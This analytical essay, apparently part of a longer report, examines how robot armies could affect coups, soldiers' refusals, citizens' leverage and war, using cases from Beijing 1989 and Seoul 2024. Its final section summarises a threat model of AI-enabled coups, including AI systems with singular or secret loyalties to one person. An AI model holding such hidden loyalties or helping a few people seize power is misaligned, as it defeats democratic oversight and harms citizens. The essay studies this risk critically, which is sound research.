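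Kulveit and colleagues argue that automating the security services would remove states' dependence on soldiers, and so remove one reason governments have had to restrain themselves. How much restraint would be lost depends on how often soldiers have actually refused orders and on whom the machines would obey.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to defend a ruler is also strong enough to remove her. Many scholars concluded that coups are most likely when a state faces a dangerous enemy, because the ruler then has to arm her generals most heavily. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that such an enemy also makes a coup less attractive, because a general who seized power would then have to deal with that enemy.

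In their model, a ruler gives a general a force of strength F, which combines his competence with his resources. Her own guards have a strength of 1. The general can stay loyal or attempt a coup, which costs him c. The state then faces a threat of strength T. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his privileges under the present ruler are worth b, and defeat is worth nothing. His expected payoffs are:

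Loyalty: b × F/(F + T)

Coup: F/(F + 1) × F/(F + T) − c

Suppose F is 4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1, so that a coup would succeed four times in five. If the threat is weak (T = 2), the coup is worth 0.43 to him and loyalty 0.33, so he rebels. If the threat is strong (T = 16), he would probably lose the country soon after winning it. The coup is then worth 0.06 and loyalty 0.10, so he stays loyal. With these numbers, he stays loyal whenever T is 8 or more.

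The ruler can also buy loyalty by raising b. Appendix C to the article gives the example of Hosni Mubarak, who let the Egyptian army run businesses, including one that produced Jeep Wranglers.

If the ruler knows how large the threat is, she can always keep the general loyal, though sometimes only by leaving the army too weak to defeat the enemy. She is in more danger when the general knows more about the threat than she does. If she expects a large threat, she gives him a large force, and if the threat turns out to be small, he can risk a coup. Asking him may not help, because a general who expects an honest answer to bring new restrictions has a reason to mislead her, and she may doubt him even when he tells the truth.

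Soldiers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing to stop an uprising, as Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to save the old ruler.

McMahon and Slantchev treat the army as one general whose whole force follows him. They acknowledge that a real plotter has to win over or neutralise units outside the plot, and that this may be harder in a large, complicated army.

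### Joining the side that will win

In *Seizing power*, Singh (2014) explains how the members of an army collectively choose a side in a coup. He examined ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, led variously by senior officers, the middle ranks and ordinary soldiers. He also drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000.

*Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do, like drivers choosing a side of the road. A colonel who learns that tanks have surrounded the palace may dislike both the president and the plotters, but he has stronger reasons to avoid joining the losers or starting a battle between two halves of the army. He therefore tries to guess what the other colonels will do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that people on the ground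 find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

This explains why plotters rush to the broadcasting station to announce a victory they have not yet won. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) compares the method to surrounding a hesitant politician with people who tell him the vote is already settled.

Sutton praised the quality of the book's data in a review for *Australian Outlook*. Singh's main statistical finding is a strong correlation between a coup's success and its leaders' ability to make success look inevitable. But plotters who already have the most support can also most easily look like winners, so the correlation probably exaggerates how much a good broadcast can achieve.

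Rulers can make it harder for coup plotters to fake victory by keeping several armed forces under separate commands. Erica De Bruin's research, discussed in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, finds that coups succeed less often against rulers who balance the army with presidential guards or militarised police.

### How often security forces defect

The best-known data on soldiers and protest come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded whether each campaign was mainly violent or nonviolent and whether the security forces defected. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in obedience as defection, not routine desertions.

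Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, defection by the security forces multiplied the odds of success rather than failure by about 4.4, which would raise an even chance of success to about 82 percent.

Defections occurred in 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones. Nearly half of the nonviolent successes came without them. Civil servants or other supporters of the regime may have changed sides instead, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. An obedient robot army would not necessarily have saved those governments.

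The data give less support to the popular idea that soldiers refuse to act against peaceful crowds. Across all the campaigns, Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent methods had no significant effect on defection, though they had expected them to make it more likely. The figures of 52 and 32 percent cover only campaigns that won, so they do not show how often soldiers refuse orders to suppress a protest.

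The sample probably also over-represents successful campaigns, because governments crush some peaceful movements before anyone records them as campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the study's major limitation, and they asked experts to look for missing failures. They also recorded each campaign only once, at its peak, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If officers join the side they expect to win, as Singh argues, some defections result from a campaign's approaching victory.

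### Beijing, 1989

On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian's superiors ordered him to have 15,000 of his troops in Beijing by 20 May, with weapons and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, to impose martial law on a city full of protesters. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite Chinese force, and had left hospital to receive the order.

A six-hour video of General Xu Qinxian's court martial appeared online in November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990.

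In Human Rights in China's transcript, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu recalls telling his superiors that a mass political movement needed a political solution. If they had to use the army, he suggested keeping it in the suburbs as a deterrent. He also proposed that the Politburo, the cabinet and the military leadership discuss the matter properly. He said the sides were clear in battle, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". He added that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

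Yet Xu did, under pressure, telephone his army's political commissar to pass on the order, adding that he could not command the operation himself. He told the court that he thought the unit should carry out the order and that only he was unwilling to take part. His lawyer cited this in his defence to distinguish passively not carrying out an order from obstructing the troops or inciting a rebellion.

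Xu's refusal removed only him from the chain of command. The prosecutor claimed that it had seriously disrupted the deployment, but his evidence for this was foreign news reports and leaflets praising Xu, none of which showed that any troops had arrived late. The army went in under other officers and opened fire on civilians on 3 and 4 June, as NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General’s Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* recounts. A refusal stops an order only if enough other people refuse too, and Xu neither organised others to refuse nor could know whether they would.

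### Seoul, 2024, and Gwangju, 1980

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members had met and voted to lift martial law, according to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*. Yoon complied about six hours after his announcement. In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

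According to the trial court's summary of its judgment, in The Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason"*, special forces had orders to force out the people inside the Assembly and keep others from entering. Arrest teams understood that they were to seize the speaker and two party leaders first. But the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had only hinted at the plan to his commanders, partly to keep it secret and partly because they might resist. The commanders guessed what he meant and believed that as soldiers they had to obey, but they also thought the plan might come to nothing.

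Kim could not openly brief or rehearse the people he needed, for fear that they would refuse, and this weakened the operation before anyone had refused. The court called the measures crude and poorly prepared. A plotter who used machines would have to hide his plan from fewer people.

The court did not find that the soldiers mutinied. Yoon had ordered them not to carry live ammunition, so the case shows little about whether they would have fired. The court found that Mok Hyun-tae, the police officer in charge of security at the Assembly, quietly let some lawmakers and officials in while enforcing the blockade, but he still received three years in prison.

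In its ruling removing Yoon from office, reproduced in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the Constitutional Court gave the troops more credit, attributing the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. Soldiers who act slowly are harder to punish than a general who openly disobeys, and in Seoul a delay of a few hours gave the Assembly enough time to vote.

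A month later, in January 2025, Yoon found more willing people in the Presidential Security Service, which he used to block investigators who had come to arrest him. An appeals court found that he had treated the service's staff like private forces (Song, 2026, *Appeals court sentences Yoon to seven years*).

South Korean troops have also killed protesters. In May 1980 they shot pro-democracy demonstrators in the city of Gwangju, and in 1996 a court convicted the former president Chun Doo-hwan for his part in the massacre and in the coup that preceded it. Special forces took part in both 1980 and 2024. One likely reason they acted differently is that Chun's generals already controlled the army in 1980, so officers could expect his side to win, while the outcome was less certain in 2024, when officers could watch live video of lawmakers climbing into the Assembly.

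### Ten units and an unlawful order

Machines could change a leader's odds of getting enough units to obey. Suppose he wants to close parliament and needs seven of the army's ten units. If each unit independently has a 50 percent chance of obeying, he has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least seven (176 of 1,024 possible combinations).

If machines replace five of the units and always obey him, he needs only two of the five human units, and his chance rises to 81 percent. If the machines always refuse unlawful orders, he can get at most five units and has no chance. The table also shows the results when the order is more or less popular with the human units.

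| Chance that each human unit obeys | Ten human units | Five machine units always obey | Five machine units refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 26% | 0% |
| 50% | 17% | 81% | 0% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% | 0% |

Of the three cases, obedient machines raise the leader's chance of success by the most percentage points when each human unit is equally likely to obey or refuse. The proportional increase is largest when soldiers find the order repugnant and each unit has a 20 percent chance of obeying. In that case, the leader's chance rises from less than one in a thousand to about one in four.

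If five of a leader's ten units are machines that refuse an unlawful order, he has no chance of carrying it out when he needs more than five units. If he needs only four, and each human unit is equally likely to obey or refuse, his chance is 19 percent, compared with 83 percent if all ten units are human. The machines must also be able to recognise an unlawful order, which is a difficult design problem.

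Machines can help the leader even if they are no more obedient than people on average. Suppose one official controls all five machine units and has a 50 percent chance of cooperating. Each machine unit then obeys half the time, just like a human unit. But the leader's chance of success rises from 17 to 41 percent, because winning over one person gives him five units.

Units do not decide independently, because officers watch one another. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such behaviour by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Suppose one of ten units will obey an order without waiting for the others, a second will obey once one other has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. All ten will obey. But if the second unit also waits for two others, only the first obeys and the attempt collapses.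 A small change in one commander's caution can therefore decide whether the leader gets ten units or one.

Now suppose five of the ten units are machines that move immediately, and the other five are the most reluctant human units, with thresholds of five to nine. The machines are enough to bring in the first human unit, which brings in the second, and so on until all ten have joined. But if everyone knows that the machines will refuse, nobody expects the leader to get seven units, so even sympathetic officers have a reason to stay in barracks.

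The same five machine units can thus make an unlawful order very likely to succeed or stop it completely, depending on whom they obey. The number of robots in an army is therefore a poor guide to the danger on its own.

### Fear, revenge and greed

Human soldiers are not always safer than machines, because they sometimes panic and shoot, avenge dead friends, loot houses or sell their loyalty. Roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines without fear or anger might follow the laws of war more faithfully than people. A robot at a checkpoint could wait for a driver to show a weapon, because waiting too long would not get a soldier killed. Machines that reliably refused unlawful orders might also have protected the demonstrators in Gwangju better than the soldiers' consciences did.

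But fear of prosecution also restrains soldiers. A South Korean officer can now expect a trial if he helps to blockade parliament. The Asia Business Daily reports that the court held that superior orders do not excuse commanders who at least implicitly recognised an insurrection and still carried out its core missions. The appeals court that condemned Yoon's use of his security service also found that public officials need not follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. If drones replace soldiers who may be deterred by the prospect of prison, that threat has to deter the people who command and program the drones.

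Robots cannot be bribed as soldiers can, but a plotter can still bribe the person who holds their passwords.

### Does a robot army end the guardianship dilemma?

A machine that does not want to rule will not stage a coup on its own account, so a ruler might hope to build as strong a robot army as she likes without fearing it. This hope is partly justified for the passive kind of betrayal that Paine describes, in which soldiers stand aside. Soldiers may do so to protect their careers after a revolution or because they have relatives in the crowd, and a robot has neither reason.

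Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, propose that regimes founded by rebels last so long because their leaders share power with military commanders. A ruler who needed fewer commanders would have less reason to share power in exchange for loyalty.

Robots can make the dilemma worse, however, if they obey a general who could use them in a coup. The earlier calculation assumed that the general could turn his whole force of 4 against the ruler. If only a quarter of his soldiers would follow him, his chance of success would drop from 80 to 50 percent, and with the same privileges and costs he would stay loyal whatever the threat. Replacing his soldiers with robots that obey every command would restore the full force, and he would rebel against any ruler who faced a threat below 8.

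The ruler could remove the general and take personal command, but she would then depend on the people who write the software, manage the passwords and send out updates. The Viasat attackers disabled thousands of modems with the network's own management commands, which some employees of any such network are authorised to send. A programmer who can change whom the machines obey may be able to take control of them without persuading any soldiers.

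A ruler with a robot army also could not be sure what her programmers know about the robots, since she probably could not check the code herself. McMahon and Slantchev's ruler is similarly unsure what her general knows about the enemy. The ruler with robots could hire a second team to inspect the first team's work, much as rulers create rival intelligence services, but she would have to trust the second team or find a way to check it too.

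Maintainers have less power, because their refusal takes time to have an effect. If a plotter's robots needed servicing every two days, like Ukraine's machine-gun robot, the mechanics could not stop him from seizing the palace on the first night, but they could make it hard for him to keep it. More durable robots or automated repair would reduce that power further.

Suppliers can refuse much earlier, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But a government that already has a working copy of the software may not need the supplier's agreement to keep using it.

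The reply that the dilemma moves to programmers, maintainers and suppliers is therefore convincing as a warning to rulers, who would still depend on people who could turn the force against them or let it fail. It is much less reassuring for citizens, because a few dozen engineers are easier to watch, pay and replace than thousands of soldiers. Engineers also make most of their decisions long before anyone gives an order they might refuse. Xu knew which city his troops would enter and who would be in the streets, whereas the engineer who wrote a robot's targeting software may have changed jobs years before anyone sends the robot into a crowd.

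## Citizens' bargaining power when fewer must fight

A government's need for soldiers can give a whole population bargaining power long before any order is given, whereas a soldier who refuses can stop one order at most. A state that wants millions of people to fight may have to offer them something in return, such as the vote, a pension, or higher taxes on people who get rich at home while others fight. If robots do the fighting, the government has less reason to offer any of these.

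### Votes and taxes in return for service

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, trace the idea to a Greek text, probably from the fifth century BC. Its anonymous author disliked democracy but thought it fair that poor Athenians had so much say, because they rowed the warships that made the city powerful. A handful of countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War. In Britain, where about four in ten men could not vote before the war, a 1918 law gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19.

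Military service does not always bring democracy. China's Communist soldiers fought in the 1940s after land reform had ended landlords' privileges, but the Party never let them choose their government. Onorato and colleagues therefore say that soldiers gain the same rights as everyone else, however limited those rights are. People have also won the vote without military service, as women in New Zealand did in 1893, in peacetime.

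The statistical evidence is stronger for taxes. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage used inheritance tax rates from 1816 to 2000 to test whether wider voting rights or mass mobilisation for war better explained why some countries taxed large fortunes heavily. They compared how rates changed in countries that mobilised and in those that did not over the same years, and did the same for countries that extended the vote. They found strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised rates and little evidence that wider suffrage did.

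Their explanation is that when a government forces poor men to risk their lives while factory owners profit from war orders, people demand that it tax the rich more, as a matter of fairness. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, then fell to 25 percent by 1925. But a government at war also needs money and may tax the rich simply because they have it, so the wartime increase does not prove that soldiers' sacrifices caused it.

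### Why armies grew and then shrank

Mass armies may have given citizens leverage, and Onorato and colleagues argue that states raised them mainly because of the railway. Soldiers can walk to a battle, but somebody has to carry their food and ammunition. Before railways, armies mostly lived off the land, and Napoleon's moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Armies of millions became possible only when trains could feed them. Their size also gave states a reason to conscript, because paying millions of soldiers a market wage would have required ruinous taxes.

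The study measures the size of thirteen great powers' armed forces between 1600 and 2000, and the share of the population serving in them. Average wartime forces almost doubled from the seventeenth century to the eighteenth, almost tripled in the nineteenth, and grew 5.7 times in the twentieth.

Onorato and colleagues tested whether either measure shifted after three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when an army first made major use of railways in combat; and 1970, a threshold year for cruise missiles. Both measures rose after 1859 and fell after 1970, but neither shifted significantly after 1789. When they added each country's railway length and whether it had cruise missiles to the analysis, more railway was associated with larger armies, and having missiles with smaller ones.

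*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) presents its findings on railways with more confidence than its findings on missiles. States that wanted big armies might have built more track, which would make railways look more important than they were, but historical evidence suggests that governments expecting war mostly took over existing lines instead. The paper has no similar check for missiles, though the published version still concludes that long-range precision weapons made mass armies less desirable.

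On this account, mass armies depended on a particular state of technology, and their era was already ending decades before anyone sent ground robots to the front. Any bargaining power citizens gained from them was also temporary.

### The inference for robot armies

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, uses similar reasoning to reach a pessimistic conclusion about democracy. States have existed for five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only about two hundred. He draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters and more to fear from refusing them. Industrialisation gave owners less to lose, because a car factory is harder for voters to divide up than a landowner's estate. It also made ordinary people more dangerous to ignore, by bringing them together in crowded cities and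 mass armies.

Garfinkel expects automation to reverse these changes. If machines did nearly all work and could suppress protests, people would gain little by striking, rioting or resisting conscription. Elites would also have more to fear from elections, because a large population living on welfare payments might vote to redistribute almost everything. He thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the normal form of government again, though over centuries rather than years. The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* similarly predicts that democracy would not survive without a middle class.

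Gartzke argues that governing by consent has been attractive partly because coercing a whole population takes so many people. By this argument, if robots let a government occupy a foreign country with few soldiers, it can also use them to coerce its own citizens with few people.

Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, argues that citizens' leverage would pass to the companies that make the machines. He doubts that a government could get it back by nationalising them, because it needs the companies to innovate quickly and their engineers might leave. But the companies have no particular reason to use this leverage on behalf of voters, and may want lower taxes or ownership of the data instead.

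### Democracies that ended conscription

Some states gave up mass armies long enough ago to test part of this argument. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, France phased out conscription by 2001 and Germany suspended it in 2011, and all three still hold competitive elections.

People can keep a right after the military need that helped them win it has gone. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, after campaigners had argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, but 18- to 20-year-olds kept the vote.

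High taxes on the rich did not last as well. The top American income tax rate fell from 94 percent in 1944 to 28 percent in 1988. The end of mass mobilisation could explain some of that fall, but so could competition between countries for investment and a change in economic thinking. Citizens could keep their votes while losing some of the policies their bargaining power once secured.

Most of the decline in military service happened before militaries used robots. About 12 million Americans were in uniform in 1945, almost 9 percent of the population, compared with 1.3 million active-duty troops now, or about 0.4 percent. If citizens' leverage were proportional to the share of the population in uniform, they would already have lost more than nine tenths of it.

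The best reply is that governments may still need millions of people in a future war, as Ukraine did in 2022. A government that expects to ask its citizens to fight one day has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably loyal in peacetime. Robots could remove that reason, even in a country without a draft.

Some autocracies have raised large armies without allowing contested elections. The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people in the Second World War, and North Korea still keeps around a million under arms. Needing soldiers gives people leverage only if they can act together, and both governments worked hard to prevent that. Military service seems to have helped people win the vote in countries where they could already organise, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient.

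### What else a government would have to automate

A government with robot soldiers would still need most of its citizens for other things. The table shows roughly what it would still need as it automated more.

| What the government has automated | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|
| Front-line fighting | Repair, supply, policing, taxes and work |
| All military work, including repair and supply | Policing, taxes and work |
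| Policing and prisons as well | Taxes and work |
| Most of the economy as well | Very little, apart from its own supporters and a few specialists |

Policing would be difficult to automate. A common rule of thumb for occupations is 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants, or 200,000 for a country of ten million. As Gartzke says, heavy bombers and submarines are poor at crowd control. Patrol robots could reduce the number of people needed, but the machines used in Ukraine still have difficulty clearing a building, and police also have to persuade witnesses to talk.

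A government with robot police would still need revenue. If most of the income it taxes is earned by workers such as nurses, drivers and programmers, a general strike would hurt it however many armed machines it owned. It could threaten people back to work, but programmers working under threat are unlikely to write good software. Garfinkel's argument therefore depends on nearly all valuable work being automated, because a robot army alone would remove only one source of citizens' leverage.

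Oil-rich states show what can happen when a government does not depend on taxpayers. Saudi Arabia has paid for generous benefits without giving its citizens an elected national parliament. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Whether democracy comes first may matter just as much for automation, because a country with independent courts and parties already has some protection that a new state would have to build.

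Elections also give leverage to people the state needs for neither war nor work. Pensioners rarely fight, and most have stopped working, but few governments in rich democracies dare to cut their pensions. Their power depends on the government obeying election results, and a person who had sole control of military robots could more easily ignore those results. An illegal seizure of power is therefore the nearer danger, because it would require far less automation than Garfinkel's scenario.

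### Casualties as a check on war

Voters can also restrain a government by turning against a war when too many of their soldiers die. The political scientist John Mueller studied American opinion on the Korean and Vietnam wars and found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. Each early casualty therefore reduced support more than a later one, since a rise from 100 casualties to 1,000 would have the same effect as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000.

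By the same formula, robots that cut casualties by 90 percent would preserve about 15 points of support, while halving them would preserve about 4.5. The formula is a rough guide based on two wars, both fought partly by conscripts. Casualties also accumulate over time, so some of the lost support may have come from weariness with a long war. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later found that Americans tolerated losses in Iraq better when they expected to win.

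Conscription strengthens citizens' check on war. In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in survey experiments that Americans were less willing to support a war if it involved a draft, mainly out of self-interest. Ending conscription may therefore have removed some of this restraint long before robots could.

Americans also seem more willing to use weapons that keep their own troops out of danger. In February 2015, 63 percent approved of the military campaign against Islamic State, which relied mainly on air strikes, but only 47 percent favoured sending ground troops, according to the Pew Research Center. The 16-point gap is only suggestive, because people were judging an existing campaign in one question and a possible escalation in the other.

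Experiments can compare weapons more cleanly by describing the same conflict to different groups and changing only the weapon. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran such experiments on Americans for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) and described the effects of drones as important but nuanced. This supports the claim that safer weapons affect public opinion, but not that they make every war popular.

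### Why cheaper wars could be more frequent

Gartzke starts from a theory in which states fight because they disagree about who would win or how much each side cares. Wars usually end in a settlement, and states look for one because both sides would save lives and money by agreeing to it before fighting.

A small example shows why lower costs could matter. Suppose states A and B are in dispute over something worth 1. A thinks it would win a war with probability *a*, and B thinks it would win with probability *b*. If the war would cost them *c* and *d*, they can find a division that both prefer to fighting unless:

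a + b − 1 > c + d

Two states can reach a deal if their combined overconfidence is no greater than their combined losses from war. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, their estimates add up to 120 percent, so their combined overconfidence is 0.2. If each would lose 0.2 of the value of what they are disputing by fighting, their losses total 0.4 and they can still reach a deal. If robots reduce each side's losses to 0.05, the total falls to 0.1, and no division satisfies both.

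When only A has robots, the costs add up to 0.25 and a deal is still possible. But A now expects 0.55 from a war instead of 0.40, so B has to offer it more. A weak state could therefore lose territory or influence to a neighbour with robots even if the number of wars does not rise. Gartzke expects more frequent, low-intensity uses of force, but he also allows that automation may mainly move conflict from some places to others.

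He also expects wars to last longer. A government that loses soldiers and keeps fighting shows that it cares about the outcome. If it loses only machines, its opponent learns much less, and may hold out in the hope that the government will give up once people start to die. In the 1991 Gulf War, weeks of bombing did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait.

### Why the violence could shift to civilians

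Gartzke predicts that robots will make civilians more attractive targets. If an army has no soldiers within reach, its enemy can surrender, destroy machines that a factory will replace, or attack people elsewhere. A government that uses robots to protect its soldiers also reveals that it is sensitive to casualties. Gartzke points out that the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993 were enough to persuade President Clinton to withdraw from Somalia.

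The side with better machines may also attack civilians if its enemy refuses to accept defeat. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War hoping that precise bombing would spare them the heavy losses of trench warfare. Their bomber crews could rarely hit military targets, and the two governments ended up bombing whole cities.

Gartzke explains a possible motive for attacking civilians but does not measure how strong it would be. Such attacks can also strengthen an opponent's resolve. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan instead of withdrawing from the Middle East. The war in Ukraine cannot show how strong the motive would be either, because Russia has bombed Ukrainian cities throughout the war but has also had plenty of soldiers to attack.

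Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) also argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers will find it politically easier to attack, even if autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than ordinary armies do. Weaker states might respond with terrorism or assassination. With fewer soldiers present, journalists and voters would also find it harder to learn what happened.

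### What people in nine countries accept

Public opinion could still restrain governments if people objected to the machines themselves. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 internet users in early 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, not at all appropriate, to 7, completely appropriate, so the midpoint is 4. These were the average ratings in four of the countries:

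| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Recommending evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Steering drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Identifying targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
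| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

The last use was the least popular in all nine countries, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. People seem to accept this use while also holding a strong principle against it. British respondents' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.13 out of 7. The survey described the weapon as a defence system, which may have made it sound more acceptable. About a quarter of respondents in Britain, Germany and Italy, and a third in France, did not rate it.

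The best predictor of support for military uses of AI was a person's opinion of AI in general. People who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated the military uses 0.45 points higher on average, while those who were one point more willing to use military force rated them 0.17 points higher. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected, perhaps because they feared that other countries would get it first.

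These are correlations, and the survey included no question about whether people would be more willing to start a war if no soldiers were at risk. The results do suggest that a government could automate its intelligence, planning and target lists without much public resistance, but might face more if it let machines kill on their own.

### Fewer deaths and the defence of small democracies

The obvious argument for military robots is that they save soldiers' lives. Parents who lose a child in a war are unlikely to be comforted that the death might discourage the next one. If robots halved the deaths in each war, total deaths would rise only if the number of wars more than doubled, and nobody has shown that it would.

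Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield. This requirement might make governments more careful, but it would mean sending people into danger partly so that voters would notice if they died. It is especially hard to defend for a country that did not choose to fight, such as Ukraine, which has less than a third of Russia's population. Severini argues that even inferior robots are worthwhile if they preserve Ukraine's limited supply of workers and conscripts.

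Robots could also change which countries are able to defend themselves. Gartzke expects military power to depend more on factories and less on how many people a country can recruit, which would help small, rich states. Russia has about 26 times as many people as Finland but only about seven times its economic output. China has roughly 60 times as many people as Taiwan and 24 times its output. These figures leave out allies, geography and the cost of labour, but they suggest that a small or ageing country would be less badly outnumbered if machines did the fighting instead of infantry.

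In a small country at risk of invasion, such as Finland, military robots may protect citizens' political power more than they weaken it. Finns would lose some leverage if their army no longer needed them, but they would lose far more under foreign occupation. This argument is weaker for a large country that is unlikely to be invaded. Its citizens have less to gain from a stronger defence, and its government has more opportunities to use robots to fight abroad without needing many soldiers.

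A richer neighbour would still outproduce a small democracy. Taiwan could build excellent drones and still run out before China, which has far more factories. Severini warns that countries like Ukraine could also come to depend on foreign companies unless they develop their own skilled workers and industry.

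## Ways to seize power with an automated force

A coup can succeed overnight, much faster than the decades it might take for citizens to lose their bargaining power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group overthrow a government, even in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote in April 2025.

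The argument has four premises. Advanced AI can replace the soldiers and officials a ruler depends on. Rivalry between states pushes armies to deploy it, perhaps before it is safe. A few people can gain control of it. And a coup needs only part of the armed forces. If all four are true, a plotter no longer has to win over many people, which has historically been the hardest part of a coup.

### How a few people could gain control

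Forethought bases the first premise partly on cost. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, each working almost five times as many hours a year as a person. For physical work, it cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A cheap robot would still have to be able to do a soldier's job, and Forethought accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

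The second premise is that an army has a reason to skip some testing if it expects its rival to automate first. An officer who warned that somebody might use the robots in a coup might struggle to persuade others, because that has never happened and the rival's robots would already be on public display.

Control could become concentrated in three ways. AI systems could have a singular loyalty, obeying one person or small group ahead of the law or the institution that uses them. They could have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than their apparent owner. Or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities such as the best cyber offence or military planning.

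Exclusive access is the most likely of these to arise without anyone planning it. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI development tends towards monopoly because a new system costs a great deal to build and very little to supply to one more customer. A company whose AI took over its research might then pull far ahead of its rivals within a year. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. Such a group would be hard to supervise because outsiders might not know what the system could do.

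Davidson estimates that a leader who diverted 1 percent of such a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people plotting for him. That may overstate the advantage, because a million planners may not do much better than a hundred if the plot depends on one general who refuses to join.

### Have a few battalions been enough?

Forethought writes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions (a battalion usually has several hundred soldiers) when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Its examples, from a book by Erica De Bruin, involved even fewer soldiers: 150 in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981.

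Gabon is a poor example. The coup took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as Forethought says. The plotters arrested President Léon M'ba and set up a provisional government, but French troops put him back in office within two days. The coup therefore failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day test. In Dahomey the soldiers did remove the president, though the major who led them gave way to another officer within days. Ghana is the best of the three examples, since Jerry Rawlings took power there and kept it until 2001, winning two elections in that time.

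A list of successes also leaves out the small groups that failed. In 1966 paratroopers in the Republic of the Congo seized part of the capital and cut its communications, but the attempt collapsed because more than 200 Cuban soldiers stationed there protected the government and the radio station. In January 2019 a group of Gabonese officers announced on the radio that they had taken power, and loyal forces defeated them the same day. Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, but these totals don't show how the odds of success vary with the size of the group.

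History therefore supports the claim that a small force can be enough, but not that it usually is. The three examples also come from poor countries with small armies and weak institutions. Forethought accepts that coups have been rare in stable democracies. It argues that this is partly because soldiers there expect one another to obey the law, and that automation would remove this safeguard.

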